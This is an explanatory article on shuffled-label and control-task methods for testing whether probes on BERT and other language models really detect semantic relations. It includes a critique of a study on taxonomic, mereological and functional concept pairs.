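# Randomised-label controls for claims that language models have learned relations

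## Probes, relations and the reason for shuffling labels

A randomised-label control is a check on claims about what a language model represents. Researchers start with labelled examples and a classifier that predicts the labels from numbers inside the model. They shuffle the labels among the examples and repeat the whole analysis. If the classifier did well on the true labels but does no better than guessing on the shuffled ones, the true labels are connected to the model's numbers in some way. The control alone often doesn't show what explains the connection.

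The claims are about relations between concepts, such as a dog being a kind of animal or a wheel being part of a car.

### Embeddings and BERT's summary token

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every list using the others. A token's list at any layer is called an embedding. Researchers also use the term for a single list that represents a word pair or a whole text. A list of 768 numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a 768-dimensional space, so researchers can measure the distance between two embeddings or study the shape that a thousand of them form, which is why they use the word "geometry".

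Much of the work on relations uses BERT, a model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained it to fill in masked words and to predict whether one passage follows another. BERT puts a special classification token, CLS, in front of every input. CLS doesn't correspond to any word, but its embedding (a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT) draws on all the other tokens as it passes through the layers, and by the last layer it serves as a summary of the whole input. For a concept pair, the input can be "wheel", a separator token and "car", and the final CLS embedding then represents the pair.

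The CLS embedding is an imperfect summary. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that, without further training, it is not a meaningful representation of a sentence, because it was trained to predict whether one passage follows another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as a bottleneck that discards information still present in other tokens and earlier layers. So if a classifier finds nothing in the CLS embedding, the information may still be elsewhere in the model.

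### Probes, held-out examples and fine-tuning

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's embeddings to predict some property, without changing the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method. The usual probe for relations is logistic regression. For each label, it multiplies the 768 numbers in the embedding by 768 weights, adds up the products and then adds a constant. It predicts the label with the highest total. Training adjusts the weights and constants so that the totals favour the right labels. With three relations, the probe has 3 × 768 = 2,304 weights and three constants.

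Success on the training examples proves very little, because a linear probe on 768 numbers can fit any labelling of up to 769 examples without error, even a shuffled one, barring unlucky alignments among the examples. Researchers therefore score the probe only on examples kept out of training. The probe has to beat the chance level, which is the accuracy expected if the embeddings carried no information about the labels. With three equally frequent labels, the chance level is one third.

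Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, give a typical case. They drew about 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They trained a logistic regression probe on 80% of the pairs and scored it on the rest, with no dictionary word on both sides of the split. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, at the best layer for each relation, the probe recognised 98% of the antonym pairs and 74% of the synonym pairs, where guessing would give about 20%. (They picked the best layer by its held-out score, which flatters the figures a little.)

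A model is "frozen" if it stays unchanged while a probe trains on its embeddings. Fine-tuning instead continues training the model itself on the labelled task. Devlin and colleagues add a classification layer about the size of a probe, then train it together with all of BERT's parameters (110 million in the smaller version). This changes the embeddings, so a good score after fine-tuning may reflect structure learned from the labels, whereas a good score from a frozen model is evidence about what its original training left in the embeddings.

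### What a relational claim asserts

*Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (Gawin, 2025), the worked case in the next section, sorts relations into three families. Taxonomic relations place a concept in a category (dog, animal). Mereological relations link a part to a whole (wheel, car), and functional relations link a thing to its use or effect (stove, cooking).

Claiming that a model represents such a relation means claiming that it encodes relational signal, which is information about how the two members of a pair are related, beyond what each member reveals alone. A probe can label pairs correctly without this information. For example, if "animal" occurs in a dataset only as the second member of taxonomic pairs, a probe can correctly label every pair that contains it from that word alone.

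Papers move rather freely between three versions of the claim, and the evidence for them differs.

The weakest claim is that the relation can be decoded, which means only that a probe trained on some pairs predicts the relation of held-out pairs better than chance.

A stronger claim is that the embeddings are organised by relation, so that pairs with the same relation lie closer together than pairs with different relations. Decoding can succeed without any such organisation. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, show that many different arrangements of brain activity patterns allow a classifier to tell two classes apart. One of their drawings has two parallel rows of points. If one row were taxonomic pairs and the other mereological pairs, and the rows were long and close together, a straight line between them would separate the two relations perfectly. Yet most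 points would be closer to a point in the other row than to the far end of their own. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, look for organisation around each single word. The words that stand in one relation to "dog", for example, should share a region, and a flat boundary should separate it from the regions of other relations. They test this with a probe, so their "geometry" is closer to decoding than Kriegeskorte and Kievit's is.

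Finally, saying that the model learned the relation implies that the information came from training, and usually also that it extends to words outside the test. Decoding cannot establish this. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from models with random weights, which had learned nothing. He also stresses that a probe shows a correlation between embeddings and a property, but not whether the model uses that property.

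### Projections and representational similarity analysis

A projection is the simpler of two common tools for checking whether embeddings are organised by relation. It plots the high-dimensional embeddings as points in two dimensions. Principal component analysis plots them along the two directions in which they vary most, while UMAP, a newer method, is designed to keep close neighbours close together. In their standard form, neither method needs the relation labels. The researcher adds them afterwards as colours and looks for patches of one colour. Reducing 768 dimensions to two loses a lot of information, so a projection is better for suggesting a pattern than for measuring one.

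Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how well the distances between embeddings match the distances a hypothesis predicts. The researcher computes a table of the distances between every two embeddings, often as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. A second table holds the predicted distances, which are 0 for two concept pairs with the same relation and 1 for two with different relations. The result is the correlation between the two tables, usually Spearman's, which compares only the rank order of the distances. For six concept pairs, two for each of three relations, there are 15 distances, and the hypothesis predicts 0 for three of them and 1 for the other twelve.

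A correlation near zero means that pairs with the same relation are no closer together than other pairs. The predicted distances take only two values while the measured ones take many, so Spearman's correlation stays below 1 even if every same-relation distance is smaller than every different-relation distance. For three large groups of equal size, the maximum is √(2/3), or about 0.82.

### Three rival explanations

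When a probe scores well or a projection shows clear groups, a careful reader will rule out more mundane causes before concluding that the model has learned the relation. Gawin names three such causes and considers the shuffled-label control enough to rule out all of them.

The first is an embedding-geometry artefact, a high score or visible grouping that comes from the general shape of the embedding space. For example, long inputs might land in one part of the space and short inputs in another, whatever they are about. If the functional pairs in a dataset happen to be long ("stove, cooking a meal") and the others short, the functional pairs will form a group, and a probe will find it. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) raises a related worry, that a probe may benefit from patterns found in any high-dimensional space. It controls for this by training the same probe on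 random vectors of the same size.

Label bias is a score that comes from how often the labels occur or from patterns in how annotators assigned them. If 70 of 100 pairs are taxonomic, a classifier that always predicts "taxonomic" is right 70% of the time without using the embeddings. If an annotator marked every pair ending in "-ing" as functional, a probe can score well by learning that pattern.

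Another problem is data leakage, where the classifier gets information about the test answers that it shouldn't have. In the simplest case, a pair such as "wheel, car" appears in both the training set and the test set, so the probe need only reproduce the stored answer. Partial overlap can matter nearly as much. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and others, who tested whether a probe on BERT could recognise hypernymy, the relation between a word and its more general term. Accuracy was above 90% when one word of each test pair had already occurred in training, but fell below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new.

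### The control on six pairs

The control takes a few lines of code. Here are six invented examples, with their true labels and the labels after one random shuffle.

| Concept pair | True label | Label after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| dog, animal | taxonomic | mereological |
| rose, flower | taxonomic | taxonomic |
| wheel, car | mereological | functional |
| page, book | mereological | taxonomic |
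| stove, cooking | functional | functional |
| broom, sweeping | functional | mereological |

The shuffle does not change the inputs, so a frozen model gives the same six embeddings as before. There are still two of each label, but knowing a pair no longer helps to predict its label.

Two pairs, "rose, flower" and "stove, cooking", kept their true labels by luck. Each pair has a two-in-six chance of getting its true label, so a shuffle leaves two of the six labels in place on average. Even a perfect judge of relations would therefore agree with the shuffled labels about a third of the time.

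Shuffling the labels breaks any link between inputs and labels, whatever its source. If a probe recognised functional pairs only by their length, it would fall to chance just as it would if it had detected the relation, because length would no longer predict the label. A fall to chance alone therefore doesn't show whether the probe relied on the relation or on length.

### The permutation test and exchangeable labels

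Statisticians have shuffled labels since the 1930s, when R. A. Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman developed the permutation test. Holt and Sullivan (2023), in *Permutation tests for experimental data*, explain the test with seven sessions of a laboratory market. The average share price was $3.71 in the three sessions where traders had plenty of cash, and $2.99 in the four where they had plenty of shares instead. They use the test to check whether this 72-cent gap could be due to chance.

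The null hypothesis is that the treatment made no difference, so the seven sessions would have produced the same prices whichever ones were labelled "cash-rich" or "share-rich". There are 35 ways to give three of the seven sessions the "cash-rich" label, all equally probable under this hypothesis. Holt and Sullivan compute the gap for each of the 35, which gives the null distribution. The real gap is the largest in that distribution, so the p-value, which is the chance under the null hypothesis of a gap at least that large in that direction, is 1/35, or about 0.029.

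For a probe, held-out accuracy replaces the price gap. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) studies this use, which was already common in computational biology. The researcher shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and records its score, repeats this many times, and then compares the real score with the spread of shuffled scores. Real datasets allow far too many arrangements to try them all, so the researcher uses a random sample of shuffles.

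Six pairs would be too few for a convincing test. There are 90 ways to assign three labels to six pairs, using each label twice. Six of these keep the true groups together and differ only in which name each group gets (all the taxonomic pairs might be called "functional", for example), and a retrained probe would do just as well on those. Even a perfect score could therefore not give a p-value below 6/90, or about 0.067.

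Shuffling labels gives a valid test only if the labels are exchangeable, meaning that under the null hypothesis every rearrangement was as probable as the one that occurred. This is not always true. Brain scans taken in quick succession resemble each other whatever the task, so *LISA improves statistical analysis for fMRI* keeps the scans in order and shuffles task labels only within a single recording run. Datasets of concept pairs can have the same problem. Diera and Scherp placed each word pair in three carrier sentences, and the three copies necessarily share a label. Shuffling the copies' labels separately would produce arrangements that could never have occurred, so each shuffle has to give all three copies the same label.

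## A worked case: BERT and three kinds of relation

Gawin applied the shuffled-label control on a small scale, with one model, 3,600 concept pairs and three classes of relation. Gawin calls relational structure in BERT "emergent" if it is already present after the model's original training on ordinary text, and "inducible" if it appears only after further training on labelled relations. Gawin concludes that it is inducible.

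### Performance and competence

The question came from an earlier experiment in *Navigating Semantic Relations*, in which Gawin, Sun and Kejriwal (2025) showed OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini a few examples of each relation and asked it to pick the right one for new pairs. When the model could choose from the full list, it chose "is a" so often that for 13 other relations it gave this wrong answer more often than the right one. Gawin saw this as a hint that language models rely on surface cues and have no abstract idea of each relation.

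The BERT study therefore has two separate measures. Performance is how well a probe can decode the relation. Competence is how far the embeddings are organised by relation, whatever words the pairs contain. (The terms come from linguistics, where competence is a speaker's knowledge of a language and performance is the use the speaker makes of it.)

A classifier might label "wheel, car" correctly because the words often occur together in text, even if BERT has no general representation of the part-whole relation. Gawin would describe this as performance without competence.

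### The concept pairs

The pairs come from ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases linked by named relations. Speer, Chin and Havasi (*ConceptNet 5.5*, 2017) assembled more than 21 million links from crowdsourced statements ("a wheel is part of a car"), online games, Wiktionary, WordNet and other sources. Gawin took 400 pairs for each of nine relations and merged the nine into three classes of 1,200 pairs each. The examples below come from ConceptNet's documentation, *Relations*.

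| Class | Relation | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomic | IsA | A is a kind or an instance of B | car, vehicle |
| Taxonomic | DefinedAs | B explains what A means | peace, absence of war |
| Taxonomic | DistinctFrom | A and B are different members of one set | red, blue |
| Mereological | PartOf | A is a part of B | gearshift, car |
| Mereological | HasA | B belongs to A | bird, wing |
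| Mereological | MadeOf | A consists of B | bottle, plastic |
| Functional | UsedFor | the purpose of A is B | bridge, cross water |
| Functional | CapableOf | A can typically do B | knife, cut |
| Functional | Causes | event A typically brings about event B | exercise, sweat |

The classes are broader than their names suggest. A third of the taxonomic class, which includes pairs such as "red, blue", doesn't place a concept in a category. HasA is often PartOf in reverse, so the mereological class contains pairs with the part first and pairs with the whole first, and the classifier never has to distinguish the two orders. Diera and Scherp did test for direction by reversing pairs such as "animal, dog" and checking whether the probe switched its answer from hypernymy to the opposite relation, hyponymy. They concluded that the models favour hypernymy and don't represent the two directions evenly.

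Some pairs in the BERT data may also carry two labels from different classes, because ConceptNet can link the same two concepts by several relations. For their earlier study, Gawin and colleagues kept only English entries, dropped links from a concept to itself and removed duplicates with the same two members. Gawin doesn't mention these filters for the BERT data.

A 70/30 split of the data gives 2,520 training pairs and 1,080 test pairs. No pair appears in both parts, but Gawin doesn't say that single words are also kept separate, so "car" could appear with "wheel" in training and with "engine" in the test.

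### Scores before and after fine-tuning

Gawin joined the two concepts with a separator token and trained a logistic regression probe on the frozen model's CLS embeddings. The fine-tuned model made its predictions with its own classification layer.

| Measure | Frozen BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| F1, functional | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| F1, mereological | 0.77 | 0.89 |
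| F1, taxonomic | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| RSA correlation | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Cohen's kappa rescales accuracy so that 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the three labels are equally common, kappa can be calculated from accuracy alone, as (0.788 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.68, so it adds no further evidence here. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its pairs that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's guesses for that class that are right.

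Fine-tuning cut the errors on the test pairs from roughly 230 to just over 100. Functional pairs were the easiest before and after, perhaps because the second member is often an action ("cross water", "cut").

The RSA correlation changes much more. A correlation of 0.77 is close to the maximum of about 0.82. In the fine-tuned model, the correlation climbs steeply from layer 5, passes 0.7 by layer 8 and stays above 0.75 from layer 9 to layer 12. Gawin describes running the same layer-by-layer analysis on the frozen model but reports only one value, 0.04, so readers can't tell whether its middle layers did any better.

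The UMAP plots match the correlations. In the frozen model's plot, the three classes are thoroughly mixed. After fine-tuning, they form recognisable groups with some overlap, and the functional pairs split into two clusters. Gawin finds the split intriguing but doesn't explain it. It may separate the Causes pairs, which link two events, from pairs that begin with a tool or an agent. Colouring the points by the nine original relations would show whether it does.

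### Whether a low RSA correlation shows a lack of competence

Gawin infers from the correlation of 0.04 and the mixed plot that BERT's knowledge of relations is "latent" but unstructured, then argues that conceptual knowledge does not emerge from co-occurrence alone. One low correlation in a model from 2018 is weak evidence for such broad claims, and it could have arisen in at least two other ways.

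One possible problem comes from cosine similarity, on which the RSA distances depend. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured the similarity of random pairs of word tokens in BERT, then removed the single dimension that contributed most and measured again. The new similarities accounted for only 21% of the variance in the old ones in the last layer, and 5% in the layer before it. So one of the 768 dimensions largely determines which embeddings count as similar, and relational structure in the other 767 could easily go unnoticed. They recommend standardising first, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They studied ordinary words, not CLS embeddings, so the problem may be milder in Gawin's data, but recomputing the correlation on standardised embeddings would be an easy check.

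The other is more general. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was a complicated nonlinear function. The network learned both perfectly, even on held-out inputs. Yet in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A principal component plot showed clear clusters for the easy feature and none for the hard one. In an RSA comparison, the network looked very much like one trained on the easy feature alone. If topic or word form is BERT's equivalent of the easy feature, BERT could represent relations reliably even though they have almost no effect on distances. The experiment shows only that this can happen, but that is enough to cast doubt on Gawin's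 definition of competence. A low correlation shows that relation type is not a major influence on the distances, but BERT might still represent relations in some other way.

The correlation of 0.04 may lie well outside the range that shuffled labels would give, because the 1,080 test pairs alone yield 582,660 distances. Gawin's statement that same-relation pairs were no more similar than others may therefore be slightly too strong.

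The high correlation after fine-tuning also needs careful interpretation. Fine-tuning trains BERT to make the three classes easy to separate, and pulling the members of each class together is a good way to do that, so some rise was to be expected, at least on the training pairs. The 90% accuracy on held-out pairs suggests that the grouping extends to new examples, but it doesn't show how tightly they are grouped. Gawin also tests only one hypothesis about the distances. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) call explaining some of the variance a very low bar for a hypothesis, and urge researchers to compare several. Obvious alternatives here would be that the distances reflect the nine original relations or the length of the input.

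### The shuffled-label control

For the control, Gawin shuffled the relation labels among the concept pairs and trained a classifier on the result. Accuracy fell to about one third, the chance level. The confusion matrix, which counts how often the classifier gave each label to the pairs of each class, had no clear pattern. With the true labels, most of the counts had been on the diagonal, where prediction and label agree. A UMAP plot showed the three classes mixed together.

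Gawin reasons that a classifier could score well on random labels only by exploiting artefacts of the dataset. Because this one scored at chance, Gawin infers that its success on the true labels must reflect information about the relations, and concludes that the accuracy and the RSA structure "are not artifacts of embedding geometry, label bias, or data leakage".

This doesn't follow, because shuffling also breaks any link between the labels and artefacts such as input length. In the discussion, Gawin attributes the frozen model's 79% to associations between cues in the input and the labels, without any abstraction of the relation. If that is correct, the control shows that BERT's embeddings are connected with the true labels, but not that the connection is relational.

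The plot adds less evidence than it seems to. Gawin says it shows the pretrained BERT model "trained on randomized labels", which could mean that BERT stayed frozen and only the probe was trained on the new labels. In that case, shuffling the labels only changed the colours of the points, and the plot had shown no groups with the true labels either. Gawin contrasts it with the plot of the fine-tuned model, but if BERT was frozen in the control, the two plots differ in whether BERT was fine-tuned as well as in their labels.

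### Questions the paper leaves open

A reader who wants to know how much the control supports would have to ask Gawin several things.

- What exactly was the accuracy on shuffled labels, and how many shuffles were there? The text gives no figure beyond "near" one third and mentions no repeats. A single shuffle can't provide a null distribution.
- Did BERT's own weights change during training on the shuffled labels? If they didn't, the control applies to the frozen model's 79%, and the three most striking results (the 90% accuracy, the 0.77 correlation and the grouped plot) have no control at all.
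- What was the RSA correlation with shuffled labels? Gawin says that the control supports the RSA result but reports no value. Nili and colleagues include a label-randomisation test for this purpose in their toolbox.
- Did the plots and the RSA use training pairs, held-out pairs or both?
- How many words did the training and test pairs share? And did any pair turn up in the other part in reverse, as "wheel, car" under PartOf and "car, wheel" under HasA?
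- How accurate would a classifier be if it saw only one of the two concepts?

The published record doesn't settle these questions. Gawin posted the paper on 13 June 2025 without a link to code, and no revised version, code or published reply seems to have followed. But BERT and ConceptNet are both public, and rebuilding the experiment would take little computing time. Devlin and colleagues needed at most an hour on one of Google's Cloud TPUs, or a few hours on a graphics processor, for each of their fine-tuning results. Anyone who rebuilds the experiment will have to draw a new sample of pairs and choose the training settings, since Gawin gives neither the learning rate nor the number of passes through the data.

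## Choosing what to shuffle

Gawin shuffled the relation labels among all the concept pairs. That is the simplest design, but a researcher can also give each word one random label, shuffle labels only among similar examples, or keep the labels and shuffle numbers between embeddings. These designs test different null hypotheses, and a probe that falls to chance under one can stay above 90% under another.

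### The null hypothesis of a free shuffle

A free shuffle tests whether labels and embeddings are independent, which means that

P(embedding, label) = P(embedding) × P(label).

If the equation holds, knowing a pair's embedding doesn't change the odds of any label. Shuffled data satisfy it by design, because the random number generator assigns labels without using the embeddings. The shuffled labels are therefore also independent of anything computable from an embedding, such as the relation, the input's length or a word's identity.

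An invented dataset has 300 concept pairs, 100 for each of three relations. The inputs are long for 80 of the functional pairs, 20 of the taxonomic pairs and 20 of the mereological pairs, and short for the rest. One model's embeddings carry information only about length. The best a probe on them can do is answer "functional" for the 120 long pairs and "taxonomic" for the 180 short pairs, which is right 80 times in each group. The probe's accuracy is 160/300, or 53%, well above the chance level of 33%. Another model's embeddings also carry information about the relation, and a probe on them classifies every pair correctly.

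A free shuffle gives each of the three equally common labels to an average of 40 of the 120 long pairs and 60 of the 180 short pairs. Length no longer predicts the label, so the probe on the first model falls to 33%. The relation no longer predicts it either, because the 100 pairs that really are functional now carry about 33 of each label, and the probe on the second model also falls to 33%.

So both models get the same shuffled score, though one encodes no information about relations beyond what length provides. Adding a dozen more artefacts to the dataset wouldn't change that score.

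A free shuffle rules out luck as the explanation for a high score if the real score lies well outside the spread of shuffled scores. It also controls for label frequency. Shuffling doesn't change how common each label is, so the shuffled score shows how much a classifier can gain by favouring the most common one. A shuffle can also expose faults in the procedure that raise the score on any labels. For example, if a researcher scores a probe on its own training examples by mistake, the probe will do well on shuffled labels too.

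Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that the embeddings carry some information about the labels and that the probe can use it on new examples. This falls slightly short of even the weakest of the three relational claims, that the relation can be decoded, because the probe may have decoded only something correlated with the relation.

There is also a theoretical reason not to be too impressed by a rejection of the null hypothesis. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, observe that two different inputs will practically never give exactly the same BERT embedding. In principle, the whole input can be recovered from the embedding, so the embedding contains exactly as much information about any label as the text does. Relation labels plainly depend on the words in a pair, so they also depend on the embeddings, and the null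 hypothesis was false before anyone trained a probe. The experiment does show that a simple probe could find this dependence from a few thousand examples.

### Shuffling embeddings against outputs

Some researchers shuffle the embeddings instead of the labels, which is equivalent as long as each embedding moves as a whole. If three examples have embeddings e1, e2 and e3 and labels A, B and C, reordering the labels as B, C, A pairs e1 with B, e2 with C and e3 with A. Keeping the labels in place and reordering the embeddings as e3, e1, e2 gives the same pairs.

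Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) use this version in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*. Their "relation" is a question about a sentence, such as what tense it is in. They tested whether a linear probe, given only the sentence's embedding, could reproduce the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers when asked the question. Their baseline, which they describe as the null hypothesis, was the same probe trained on randomly permuted embeddings. When the question was which of 20 languages a sentence was in, the probe trained on unpermuted embeddings matched Llama 3.1's answers almost perfectly (F1 = 0.98).

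In another case, Valer and colleagues asked the smaller model Gemma 2 whether sentences were subjective or objective, and it gave nearly the same probabilities every time. Shuffling changes little when the outputs hardly differ, so the baseline came quite close to the model's answers without any usable information about the sentences. Its error was only 0.16, where 0 is a perfect match. They therefore also compute a score, from 0 to 1, for how far the model's answers have collapsed into one, and Gemma 2 scored 0.91 on this question. For labelled concept pairs, the equivalent check is to count the labels.

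### One random label per word

The best-known randomised control for probes is a different procedure. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced it to measure how much a probe could memorise. A probe might do well by memorising words during its own training, and its score would then be weak evidence about the linguistic content of the embeddings.

Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence as a singular noun, an adverb and so on, with 45 possible tags. They distinguish a word type, such as "market", from its tokens, which are its separate occurrences in the text. To build the control task, they went through the vocabulary and drew one random tag for each word type, with probabilities that matched how often each tag occurs in real text. Every token of the type then got that tag, whatever the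 sentence. "Market" might be an adverb throughout. They trained the same kind of probe on the real tags and on the random ones, and compared the two:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The embeddings came from the first layer of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
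| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are practically tied on the real tags, but on the control tags the large probe with a hidden layer beats the linear one by more than 20 points. Someone comparing only real-tag accuracy might choose the large probe for its extra tenth of a point, even though it is much better at memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units reduced memorisation considerably. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a network by switching off random units during training, slightly raised the large probe's control accuracy, to 93.4%, instead of lowering it.

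Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for a grammatical relation between words, which is closer to the case of concept pairs. The real task was to find the word that a given word depends on, as "red" depends on "car" in "the red car". For the control, they chose at random whether each word type would always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

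### Why a free shuffle gives chance and a control task doesn't

Both procedures use random labels, so it is easy to cite one and run the other. The results should look completely different.

Suppose that "market" occurs ten times in a corpus, seven times in the training data and three times in the test data. In the control task, all ten occurrences have the same random tag, so a probe that can recognise the word and remember its tag will get all three test cases right. In a free shuffle, each occurrence gets its own random tag, so a probe that memorises the seven training tags still has to guess the three test tags. Hewitt and Liang draw this distinction when they contrast their tasks, which have a strong but non-linguistic structure, with earlier experiments that randomised every example separately and left no structure.

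In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the part-of-speech control on OpenAI's GPT-2 with a different collection of English text. Logistic regression scored 48.8% on the control tags, and a probe with a hidden layer scored 69.6%. If they had shuffled the real tags token by token, neither probe could have been expected to score above about 12.6%, the share of the most common tag.

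This leads to two opposite mistakes. Researchers may shuffle labels freely, find chance accuracy and conclude, citing Hewitt and Liang, that their probe doesn't memorise. But with freely shuffled labels, even a probe that memorised every training example would score at chance on held-out examples. Its memorising would show in its accuracy on the training examples. Conversely, a reader who expects every randomised control to give chance accuracy may mistake a control accuracy of 71% for a bug, when it is the measurement the control was meant to produce.

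For concept pairs, a researcher has to decide what counts as a type. If each distinct pair gets one random label and occurs only once in the data, the control task becomes a free shuffle and can't detect memorising. The researcher has to assign the random labels to something that recurs, such as the second word, so that every pair ending in "car" might become taxonomic and every pair ending in "animal" functional. Hewitt and Liang give the ceiling for such a task, which is the share of test items whose type occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If 60% of the test pairs end in a word that also ended a training pair, and three labels are equally common, a perfect memoriser scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/3, or 73%. If Gawin's probe scored close to 73% on random labels, its 79% on the true labels would be much less impressive.

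A low control score would exclude only rote memorising. The probe could still depend entirely on a single-word cue. For example, it could learn that the second member of a functional pair usually names an action, and apply this rule to actions it had never seen. The rule doesn't depend on how the two members are related, but it would still produce high selectivity because it works on the true labels and fails on random ones.

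Belinkov remarks that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences. Concept pairs fall somewhere in between. Choosing the recurring item is a matter of judgement, and a paper should state which item it chose.

### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probes need controls, but they object to this one. They argue that it removes ambiguity. The English word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has the same tag everywhere in the control task, which makes the control easier in that respect than the task it is meant to match. They also consider the control trivial, because the best solution is a lookup program with no trained parameters that returns the tag each word had in the training data and assigns the most common tag to new words.

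Both points are correct, but neither is a serious objection. Hewitt and Liang wanted a task that a probe could solve only by memorising. The lookup program memorises perfectly, so its score is the maximum possible on that task.

Pimentel and colleagues' more serious objection is that choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, even though much of knowing a language is memory. Nobody can deduce what a word means from general rules. They think a researcher should always pick the most accurate probe because, on their account, probing aims to estimate how much information the embeddings contain about the labels, and a weaker probe gives a worse estimate. They see no difference between a probe that extracts linguistic structure and one that learns the task.

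That view is defensible for parts of speech but much less attractive for relations. A probe that has memorised the usual label of pairs containing "animal" hasn't found any relational signal, however accurate it is. For relations, memorising is the rival explanation for a probe's accuracy, so a control that measures it is worth having.

As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which change the embeddings and leave the labels alone. They replace each contextual embedding with a fixed vector for the word, which doesn't depend on the sentence, and ask how much information about the label is lost. The measure is

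gain = I(label; embedding) − I(label; fixed word vector),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In English text, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. Knowing its embedding from a multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits, and knowing its fixed vector from a tool called fastText left 0.39. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages they studied, the estimated gain was zero or negative. A true gain can't be negative, so those estimates reflect the difficulty of training a good probe on limited data.

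The comparison is easy to interpret because it shows what context adds to the word alone. The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz showed in 2020 that the two criteria are almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments.

Li and colleagues raise a different problem. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe can learn a control task. If so, the choice of model should hardly matter. Li and colleagues tested this by running the control on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a method of their own, which trains a series of vectors placed in front of the input so that GPT-2 itself produces the label.

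| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained prompt | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| Probe with a hidden layer | 69.6% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 48.8% | 35.8% |

Every score falls, the first one drastically, so control accuracy depends on the embeddings as well as the probe. The selectivity ranking was also odd. The trained prompt had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on trained GPT-2 (19.8, against 24.4 and 40.8), which should mean it is the most prone to learning the task by itself, but it learned almost nothing on the random network.

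Hewitt and Liang's own results also suggest that control scores depend on the embeddings. With a linear probe, they found a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second. Accuracy on the real tags was slightly lower on the second layer, but control accuracy fell further, from 71.2% to 65.2%. They suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, which is further from the original words. It seems best to treat a control score as a measure of how easily a particular probe can identify words from particular embeddings. This is the right measure for checking whether a score could come from memorising, but a poor basis for ranking probes or models.

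A third group of researchers thinks a careful split of the data makes the control unnecessary. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) probed language models for the number of times a letter occurs in a word. No word appeared in more than one of their training, development and test sets. They ran no control tasks because they thought this split already prevented memorising.

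Hewitt and Liang's formula for the ceiling implies that Datta and colleagues are right about whole words. If no test word occurred in training, nothing the probe has memorised about words will help, and the control can't rise above chance. But models often divide a word into several tokens, and in those cases their word-level probe used the embedding of the last one. Two different words can end in the same token, so a probe might still memorise something about endings. Datta and colleagues closed this possible gap in a separate experiment on single tokens, where no token type appeared in more than one set. For concept pairs, a split has to keep individual words, not just whole pairs, from appearing in more than one set. Even a strict lexical split deals only with memorising, not with input length or cues that generalise to new words.

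### Shuffling within matched groups

If a researcher suspects a particular artefact, the most direct approach is to shuffle labels only among examples that are alike in the suspect variable, which leaves the artefact intact. This tests a weaker and more interesting null hypothesis, that labels and embeddings are independent once that variable is known.

In the invented dataset of 300 pairs, the suspect variable is length. A within-length shuffle moves labels among the 120 long pairs and, separately, among the 180 short pairs. The long pairs still have 80 functional labels, so length predicts the label exactly as well as before. Any other feature that predicted the label within a length group no longer does.

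| Information in the embeddings | True labels | Free shuffle | Shuffle within length groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 53% | 33% | 53% |
| Length and relation | 100% | 33% | 53% |

The free shuffle gives the same result for both models. In the within-length shuffle, the first model's score doesn't change, so length explains all of it. The second model's score drops from 100% to 53%, and length can't explain those 47 points. This test compares the real score with the score on the shuffled labels, which may be far above chance. A paper that reports a within-group shuffle but compares the real score with the chance level of one third loses the benefit of shuffling within groups.

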